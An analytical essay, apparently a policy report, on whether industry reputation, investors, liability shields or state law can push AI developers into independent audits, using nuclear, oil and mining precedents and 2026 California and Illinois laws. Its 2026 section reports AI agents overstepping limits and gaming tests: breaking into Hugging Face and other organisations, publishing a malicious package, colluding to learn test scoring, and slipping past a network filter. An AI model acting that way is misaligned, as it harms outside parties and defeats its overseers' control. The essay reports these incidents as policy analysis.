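### How nuclear operators police one another

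The best precedent for this view comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The plant contained most of the radiation, but the accident frightened the public and the industry. Later that year, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, which Barnett and King quote, the institute's first chairman recalled realising that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

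According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), teams that include staff from other power companies visit each plant and judge it against standards that often go beyond the law. The plant gets a written report and a numerical score. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind. INPO also monitors plants between visits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Companies can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, and INPO writes up any serious gap as an area for improvement.

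If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though by 2007 it had never needed to.

Power companies take INPO seriously partly because two other organisations back it. The first is the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a reactor down. King and Lenox note that Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

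The second is the insurance industry. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the power companies' mutual, reads INPO's reports to decide whether it can insure a plant. INPO says that a suspended member would find it harder to get insurance. According to slides published by CSIS, a plant's INPO rating also affects its insurance costs, and pressure from INPO can lead to shutdowns and leadership changes. Even so, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

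Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks money mattered more than reputation from the start. In his view, Three Mile Island made operators realise that the Price-Anderson Act had turned them into one another's insurers. INPO's account emphasises that one company's actions affect all the others, which fits both explanations. An industry that shared only a reputation might have founded a much weaker organisation.

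American plants certainly improved. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns in a year. The NRC and the insurers deserve some of the credit. Operators also acted out of self-interest, because a reactor that runs without interruption makes more money.

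INPO has also been slow to get results at some plants. A chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, records that INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in December 1984. The following year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The NRC did not order the plant to shut until March 1987. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. INPO, which had by then been inspecting American plants for more than 20 years, blamed a poor safety culture at the plant.

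### Why other industries have not copied INPO

AI developers would find it harder than nuclear power companies did to let one another inspect their work. Power companies faced relatively little competition when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so a company lost little by showing another how it operated. AI developers compete for the same customers and have valuable secrets. Independent engineers could do the inspections instead of rivals, but an industry group would still need a way to punish a developer that ignored the findings, and no American agency licenses frontier developers as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors.

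Oil companies raised similar objections after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The presidential commission on the disaster suggested a body like INPO for offshore drilling. It argued, in a passage quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, that the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst performers. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* called the idea intriguing but warned that companies would worry about exposing proprietary information. It added that antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, is a bigger obstacle for oil companies than for regulated utilities.

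The American Petroleum Institute already wrote safety standards for the industry, but it was also the industry's chief lobbyist. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the institute's lobbying had compromised its work on standards. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's proposals had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The institute had also resisted, for years, a rule requiring every company to have a full safety management system.

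The commission found that between 2004 and 2009, workers on offshore rigs died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies, with the same reputations, operated in both. Differences in regulation and working culture seem to have mattered much more than reputation.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King has since said that successful industry programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and that they need clear, impartial checks. On this view, a shared reputation can start an industry programme, but enforcing it takes pressure from outside the industry.

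### Investors and mining waste

Investors can sometimes supply that outside pressure. After the Brumadinho dam collapsed in 2019 despite its stability certificate, the Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's public pension funds led investors in asking hundreds of mining companies to disclose where they stored their waste and how safe the dams were. The United Nations Environment Programme, an investors' network and the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry body, then convened experts to write the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, published in August 2020.

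A mining company that follows the standard makes a senior executive answerable for its dams, brings in independent reviewers, consults the people who live nearby and publishes information about the risks. ICMM's members agreed to comply by August 2023 at the dams whose failure would do the most harm, and by August 2025 at the rest.

A pension fund that owns shares in twenty mining companies has less reason to free-ride than any one of those companies. If a disaster at one company lowers the share prices of the other nineteen, the fund loses money on all twenty. Large investors could put pressure on AI developers for the same reason. An ordinary pension fund already owns shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia.

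But ICMM's members account for only about a third of the world's mining industry. A small or state-owned company that doesn't need money from these investors has much less reason to follow the standard. The careless developer in the earlier example might be in the same position. Dams also fail too rarely for anyone to know yet how many collapses the standard has prevented.

The investors also acted late. Another Brazilian dam, half-owned by Vale, collapsed in 2015 and killed 19 people, but the industry got its global standard only after a second collapse killed 270.

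### What happened to AI developers in 2026

AI had its own accidents in 2026, though much smaller ones. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it was an outsider. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

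METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had such incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

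If shared reputation disciplines developers, these incidents should have harmed them and led them to put pressure on one another. Developers did accept some real losses, but their business continued.

| 2026 | Steps that developers took | Business news |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed a pause of several weeks in its riskier training. | Reports put yearly revenue, at current rates, above $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. |
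| September | OpenAI paused training and other work involving tools on its most capable models, and reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies promised to admit outside evaluators. | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. |
| October and November | Anthropic let in six METR employees, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluation groups. | Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. |

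The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Holding back a new flagship gives a developer's rivals time to catch up.

Signs that customers or investors punished anyone are much harder to find. At the end of September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. A rise from $40 billion in under seven weeks is so steep that the two reports may have measured different things. The figure for Anthropic came from a single unnamed source. Still, the reports consistently show revenue growing at both companies, so any customers who left over the break-ins were not enough to stop that growth. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra only eight days after METR published its account of the attack.

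Barnett and King's study helps explain the calm. They left out 15 chemical accidents that neither injured nor killed anyone, because a preliminary analysis had found such accidents too minor to affect even the responsible firm's share price. The break-in at Hugging Face was an alarming sign of what AI agents might do, but it did not kill anyone. It evidently did not ruin Hugging Face either, since Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion.

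### Promises that nobody can enforce

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for developers to slow down. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whatever other companies did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

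This is the clearest case in AI of one developer's promise prompting a rival to match it. The agreements with evaluators that followed were much more than public relations. But a developer that breaks such a promise loses only some of its reputation. It also chooses its own evaluators and negotiates what they may see. An INPO member, by contrast, has to accept INPO's standards and can lose its insurance.

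On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord resembles Responsible Care in its early years. Both call for procedures but leave each company much freedom in how to carry them out. But the accord includes an outside auditor from the start, which the chemical industry took about 16 years to require. The accord could become stronger if the government bases rules on it. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", which gives at least one official a reason to ask how the companies are doing. Without a penalty, though, the developer most in need of an audit can sign the accord, appoint an undemanding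 auditor and get the same public credit as everyone else.

### Why developers changed course

Concern for the industry's reputation is only one possible reason for what developers did, and several others would have pushed them the same way.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI could not control its agents. On 20 September, after the summer's pauses, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI would have had good reason to stop even if nobody outside found out, because the next agent to escape might damage its systems or expose it to lawsuits.

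Fear of the law is harder to separate from reputation, because a bad reputation hurts an industry partly by inviting regulation. In September a senator opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the leading developers, although Axios reported that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. But the president was promising never to "stifle" AI. Developers therefore had some reason to fear new laws, but much less than power companies had after Three Mile Island. Those companies already answered to a regulator that could close their plants.

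Staff and Amodei's own convictions probably mattered as well. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. The incidents may also have given Amodei a better moment to make an argument he already believed.

The pauses fit all of these explanations. The pledges are better evidence for the reputation view, because Altman's followed Amodei's within days and he presented it as a response. But Amodei wrote after Anthropic's models had broken into other people's systems, so he had his company's reputation to protect as well as the industry's. The reputation view also predicts that careful developers will press careless ones hardest. But in September the pressure mostly produced agreement between two companies that already had safety policies and were working with outside evaluators.

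### Warnings that arrive in time

Shared reputation can make an industry safer only if an accident damages that reputation before a catastrophe happens. People have to notice the accident, trace it to a developer, and still be able to demand changes afterwards. Three Mile Island met all these conditions. Everyone knew which reactor had failed, and hardly anyone was physically harmed. The oil spill commission wrote that the reaction to the accident kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

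There is some reason to hope that AI will get a warning like that, because it is a very unfamiliar technology. Barnett and King cite research which found that a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can cause great alarm if it seems to be a sign of worse to come, whereas a train crash with many deaths may cause little because people understand trains.

But AI accidents can be hard to notice. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations from April onwards, and the public learned of it at the end of July. The Hugging Face attack became public sooner because the victim noticed it and chose to disclose it.

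Blame may also be hard to assign. If terrorists released an engineered virus, investigators might never find out whether an AI model had helped, let alone which one. The terrorists might have used several, or a freely available model running on their own computer. If nobody can trace a disaster to a particular developer, the public may blame all developers equally. Being careful then does less to protect a developer's reputation, so each developer has more reason to leave the effort to others.

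The worst possibility is that the catastrophe comes first. If near misses and catastrophes happen at random, and there are *N* near misses for every catastrophe, the chance that a near miss comes first is

*N* / (*N* + 1).

With ten near misses for every catastrophe, the chance is about 91%, but with one for every catastrophe, it is 50%. The ratio probably varies a lot between dangers. Agents that exceed their permissions produce many small accidents, and developers have already had several to learn from. An engineered virus might produce none, because a failed attempt could stay secret and a successful one could cause a pandemic.

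Even after a timely warning, the industry would have years of work to do. Responsible Care began almost five years after Bhopal, and some of INPO's own members challenged it throughout its first five years. In the earlier example of six developers, one of them careless, the chance of a catastrophe was about 2.5% a year. If developers took five years after a clear warning to build something as strong as INPO, and the risk did not fall in the meantime, the chance of a catastrophe during those five years would be about 12%.

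## The view that law must create the demand for verification

America's nuclear operators accepted one another's inspections partly because a government agency could close their plants. Several scholars and lawmakers want to back AI auditing with a similar power. If the law required developers to pass an independent check before doing business, nobody would have to persuade customers, insurers or rivals to ask for one.

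In the running example, the developer refuses a safeguard because adopting it would lose the company $150 million a year. Suppose the law bars developers without the safeguard from a market where the company earns $2 billion a year in profit. Adopting it is now more profitable than refusing, even if the company's executives think a disaster is impossible and even if it could never pay the victims. A careless rival faces the same rule, so it can no longer win customers by skipping the safeguard and charging less.

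Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that only a government can set a baseline for everyone, decide who is liable, and license and dismiss the private bodies that do the checking. Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that promotes IVOs, so he has a stake in the argument. Their examples include the American railways, which agreed among themselves on time zones and track gauges, and the private body that oversees stockbrokers, which works under a government regulator. The difference makes sense because every railway gained from matching its neighbours' tracks, while some brokers gain from cheating. A safeguard that mostly protects outsiders is closer to the brokers' case.

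### How regulatory markets would work

The best-known design comes from Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who then also had a post at OpenAI, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They thought officials knew too little about AI to write good technical rules, and that industry bodies had no democratic right to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their solution divides the work:

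1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how many fraudulent payments a bank's AI system approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences, and the government judges whether their methods achieve that outcome.
3. The law requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, though they can choose which one.
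4. The regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalises violations.
5. The government oversees the regulators and can take away their licences. Hadfield and Freedman list three grounds for this: a misleading plan, a loss of independence, and methods that new technology has made obsolete.

Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will produce better ways of regulating. For example, a private bank regulator might build software that continually samples transactions, and it would win clients if the software cost banks less than a team of inspectors. But a regulator can also win clients by being lenient, and the threat of losing its licence is supposed to prevent that.

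The threat is credible when the government can see results. If one regulator's banks approve twice as much fraud as another's, officials will notice within months. Catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators this way. In the earlier example of six developers, making the careless one as safe as the others cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from about 2.5% to 0.6%. A regulator that achieved this would have a 94% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, but a regulator that achieved nothing would still have a 78% chance. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires the technical knowledge they were assumed to lack.

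A government could avoid part of this problem by choosing outcomes it can measure, such as how often skilled testers get a model to help with a biological weapon, or how often experimental agents escape from a test. It could also have its own testers repeat a sample of each regulator's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This would catch lazy and dishonest regulators, but it would not show whether the chosen measures were closely related to the real danger.

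Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent for creating demand by law. American regulators recognised certain agencies and wrote their ratings into the rules on what banks and other investors could hold, which created much of the demand for ratings. But the companies that issued the securities chose and paid the agency, and they wanted high ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those that got the top rating in 2006.

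### Offering legal protection instead

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, prefers a voluntary scheme. In *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that nobody yet knows how to measure whether an AI system is safe, or even how to state the goal precisely. He says private bodies can experiment and change course quickly, whereas governments have to apply fixed and predictable rules because they can imprison people. Ball admits that his approach requires a good deal of trust in the AI field, and he wants transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies.

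His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a bargain in which the government authorises private certifiers, and developers that choose to join receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. That protection gives developers a reason to join that doesn't depend on anyone's concern for outsiders.

The reward can be large. Suppose the developer in the running example is worth $100 billion and would certainly lose in court after the disaster. With a 0.2% yearly chance of disaster, its expected liability is $200 million a year. Under ordinary liability, the developer would refuse the safeguard, which costs a net $150 million but only halves the risk, saving it $100 million. If a certificate requires the safeguard and brings complete immunity, the developer joins, because the same $150 million now removes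 the full $200 million liability.

However, a liability shield is worth only as much as the liability it removes. Outsiders generally have to prove negligence. If they had an even chance of succeeding, complete immunity would be worth $100 million a year, and the developer would choose not to get certified. A bigger disaster wouldn't make the shield more valuable, because the developer can't lose more than it owns.

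Some proposals offer developers weaker protection than immunity. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill that would give developers who submit to verification a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. A court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victims proved otherwise. If this lowered the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 20%, and the safeguard halved the risk, the developer's expected liability would fall from $100 million a year to $20 million. The $80 million saving would cover only about half of the shortfall.

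Developers might still join for protection from everyday lawsuits. If the shield also saved this developer $100 million a year in claims over smaller accidents, the total of $180 million would be enough to justify joining. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers could offer verified developers lower premiums and that buyers could require verification. These incentives would help to the extent that insurance and purchasing rules work.

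Under this bargain, victims give up some of their right to compensation. The presumption reduces expected payments to outsiders by $80 million a year, but the safeguard reduces their expected harm by $500 million, leaving them $420 million a year better off. If a lenient certifier approves the developer without a working safeguard, the presumption still reduces outsiders' expected compensation by $60 million a year, and they get nothing in return. They would then be worse off than with no certificate at all.

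A liability shield also gives a certified developer less reason to do more than the standard requires. Under ordinary liability, the developer would have some reason to act on a new danger before the certifier noticed it. Continually improving the standard might not fully replace that incentive.

### What happened to California's bill

California's SB 813 began as a version of Ball's bargain. The digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the early bill would have had the state's Attorney General choose private bodies to certify AI models. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball had taken a consulting role, as the bill's source.

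By January 2026 the bill had dropped the presumption and replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission. In mid-2026, according to a California Assembly analysis, it still included the commission and mentioned audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final text dropped both and gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, which must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The Senate accepted this version 37 to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

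The bill that became law doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It replaces the presumption of care with a sentence that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls the meaning unclear but says courts may count an audit in a developer's favour. An audit could also help the victims if it recorded a fault that the developer then didn't fix, so a developer with something to hide has a reason not to request one.

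An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This forbids the crudest kind of influence, but a developer can still hire a more lenient IVO the next year.

On the same day, Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, which covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that auditors will have to register with the state, avoid financial interests that could affect their judgment, and not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit. The final law has no waiting period, so an auditor could start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

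Together, the two laws regulate who may sell AI audits in California but don't require developers to buy any. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, calls its framework voluntary.

### Which laws require an audit

Illinois went further in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

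| Law or proposal | Must developers have an audit? | What a developer gains from one |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (signed September 2026) | No | A court may take it into account |
| Ohio bill (proposed) | No | A presumption of reasonable care |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Yes, every year | It obeys the law |
| California's November recommendations (not yet law) | Yes, during training, development and deployment | It obeys the law |

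Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme. Congress could set a national requirement, but the proposed FRONTIER Act, like any other pending bill, will lapse if it isn't passed by early January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

California may soon join Illinois. Nine days after Newsom signed the two laws, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for the register of auditors from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on 1 January 2029. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to place IVOs inside every large frontier developer, and whether to have them check the safety plans and risk assessments that developers already have to file.

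The agency's report came out on time, and Newsom presented it two days later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists Hadfield among the four outside experts who advised on it. The proposal closely resembles her regulatory market. The state would set the baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, adds that licensed independent verification organizations would turn the standards into tests.

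The IVOs would also have to give the state their unredacted findings, so at least some officials could judge whether redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic were justified.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says that the state could revoke an IVO's licence and that the report asks lawmakers to consider having officials assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they will be invited back. Auditors assigned by officials would have much less reason to fear losing work if they displeased a developer.

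The proposal would also give officials a power similar to the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant. They could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer would have to obey at once but could ask a court to suspend the order. An IVO's warning would then reach someone able to act on it, whereas the regulator in Gujarat barely read the audits it received.

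None of this is law yet. California's legislators return on 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. SB 813 lost its strongest parts in the legislature, and developers will probably resist a compulsory version more than they resisted a voluntary one.

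### Capture and the cost of entry

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, worries about capture, in which an industry gains control of the bodies that regulate it. SB 813 gives AI companies some influence because the working groups that advise on its standards must include engineers from competing companies as well as safety experts. The agency must also, where practicable, accept audits that companies have already had for similar purposes. According to the law firm's summary, these might include audits under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that doesn't require any specific controls, after a check for gaps. If the agency is lenient about those gaps, developers could satisfy the state with certificates they already hold.

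Voluntary schemes are also open to capture, as the American Petroleum Institute's standards were, but capture does more damage in a compulsory scheme. Campaigners who distrust a voluntary certificate can set up a stricter one and ask customers to prefer it. If a weak standard has the force of law, a developer that meets it can say that the state considers it safe. Supporters of regulatory markets can reply that a licence can be revoked. California's IVOs must report their methods and any relevant changes in their funding to the legislature each year, so critics will at least know what to examine for signs of capture.

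The centre's other worry is that compulsory verification would keep new companies out. A $5 million audit would cost a start-up with $50 million in revenue 10% of that revenue, compared with 0.025% for a developer with $20 billion. Large developers might even welcome the expense. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. California's existing frontier AI law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It isn't clear whether the November proposal would keep such a limit. The governor's announcement refers to standards for all AI companies, while Anadolu's account mentions only major developers of advanced models.

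An exemption for companies with little revenue could miss dangerous models, because such a company can still train one if investors fund enough computing power. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether it exceeded the threshold.

### Different rules in different states

The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, objects to fragmentation. If ten states each demanded a separate $5 million annual audit, a developer would spend $50 million a year, a third of the shortfall in the running example. The tenth audit would probably find little that the first nine had missed. Auditors are also scarce, so repeating one another's work would leave them less time to examine developers that nobody has audited.

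A federal law would solve this, and Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework as a minimum. States could also accept audits by one another's licensed verifiers, and SB 813 already directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where it can. But if every state accepts the others' licences, developers will look for a verifier licensed in the most lenient state. States would have to agree on a minimum standard and be willing to stop recognising licences from any state that fell below it.

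Fragmentation is a good argument for national rules, but a weaker one for having no rules while Congress fails to act. One strict state can do a lot because so much of the industry is in one place. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California, and safer training there protects people everywhere. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also expect how California implements its existing frontier law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

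### Secret projects and scarce experts

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, doubts that private verification suits development that a state controls or keeps secret. A defence ministry building its own model would hardly let a private company with clients in several countries examine it. The government would also license the verifier, direct the developer and write the standard, so the verifier would have nobody independent to report to.

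Secrecy inside private companies is less of an obstacle if the law covers the right activity. A rule about products on sale would miss a model that a developer uses only for its own research, but California's proposal also covers training and development. The state can enforce those requirements on a laboratory within its borders even if the laboratory sells nothing there. The developer could move away, but it would have to persuade its researchers to move too.

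Verifiers' lack of skill is a more immediate problem. A law that requires audits next year can't produce experienced auditors by then. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the state will have to either approve weaker auditors or make developers wait, and developers will press it to approve the weaker auditors.

Hadfield and Clark expect guaranteed customers to attract investment in better tools and more staff. LEED expertise spread around Californian cities that promised to buy green buildings, which gives this view some support. A government could also phase the requirement in, starting with the few developers whose models are most capable and with claims that auditors can already test. This would leave some dangers unexamined for years, but a certificate limited to testable claims would at least be accurate.

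### Licences that other countries accept

An AI model trained in one country can harm people in all the others, so a national law protects citizens from only some developers. Hadfield and Clark imagine private regulators holding licences in many countries at once. Each government could choose the outcomes it requires, but one that asked for something unusual might have to pay extra, because fewer regulators would offer it.

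Hadfield and Freedman go further and suggest that a country could admit only AI systems checked by a verifier licensed by a government in a trusted network. A small country with no AI experts of its own could then refuse unverified models by relying on the work of California or Britain. Each developer would have a stronger reason to get verified, since many markets would require an audit and all of them would accept the same one.

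It would do very little about a developer that sells nothing in those markets. The developer might serve only domestic customers or release its model as a free download. It loses no sales by being shut out, so it can be as careless as its own government allows.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes putting pressure on that government instead. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies, for how well they oversee AI. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to them.

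Aviation works somewhat similarly. The American authorities assess whether other countries supervise their airlines properly, and airlines from a country that fails can't add new services to the United States. This restricts even well-run airlines, which gives them a reason to demand better supervision from their governments.

Suppose a careless developer earns $1 billion a year at home and exports nothing, but its country sells $100 billion a year of cars and machinery to participating countries. If the manufacturers use the developer's model in their factories, they could lose those sales. They would want the government to regulate the developer or would switch to a certified foreign model. The chip ban affects the developer more directly, because the developer needs new chips to train its next model, whoever its customers are.

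Both penalties are hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car which AI system helped to design it, so importers would have to trust documents from the country they were trying to discipline. The bans would also hurt the countries that imposed them. They might accept that harm if the target were a small trading partner, but much less readily if it made a large share of their goods. A country that makes its own chips, or already has enough of them, would have less to fear from losing chip imports.

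Neither approach does much once anyone can download a model. Bans might persuade the developer's government to stop the next release, but copies of the last one would stay on computers worldwide. A government that trained a dangerous model in secret could also keep its country's certificate, unless it had agreed to let foreign inspectors look for undeclared projects.
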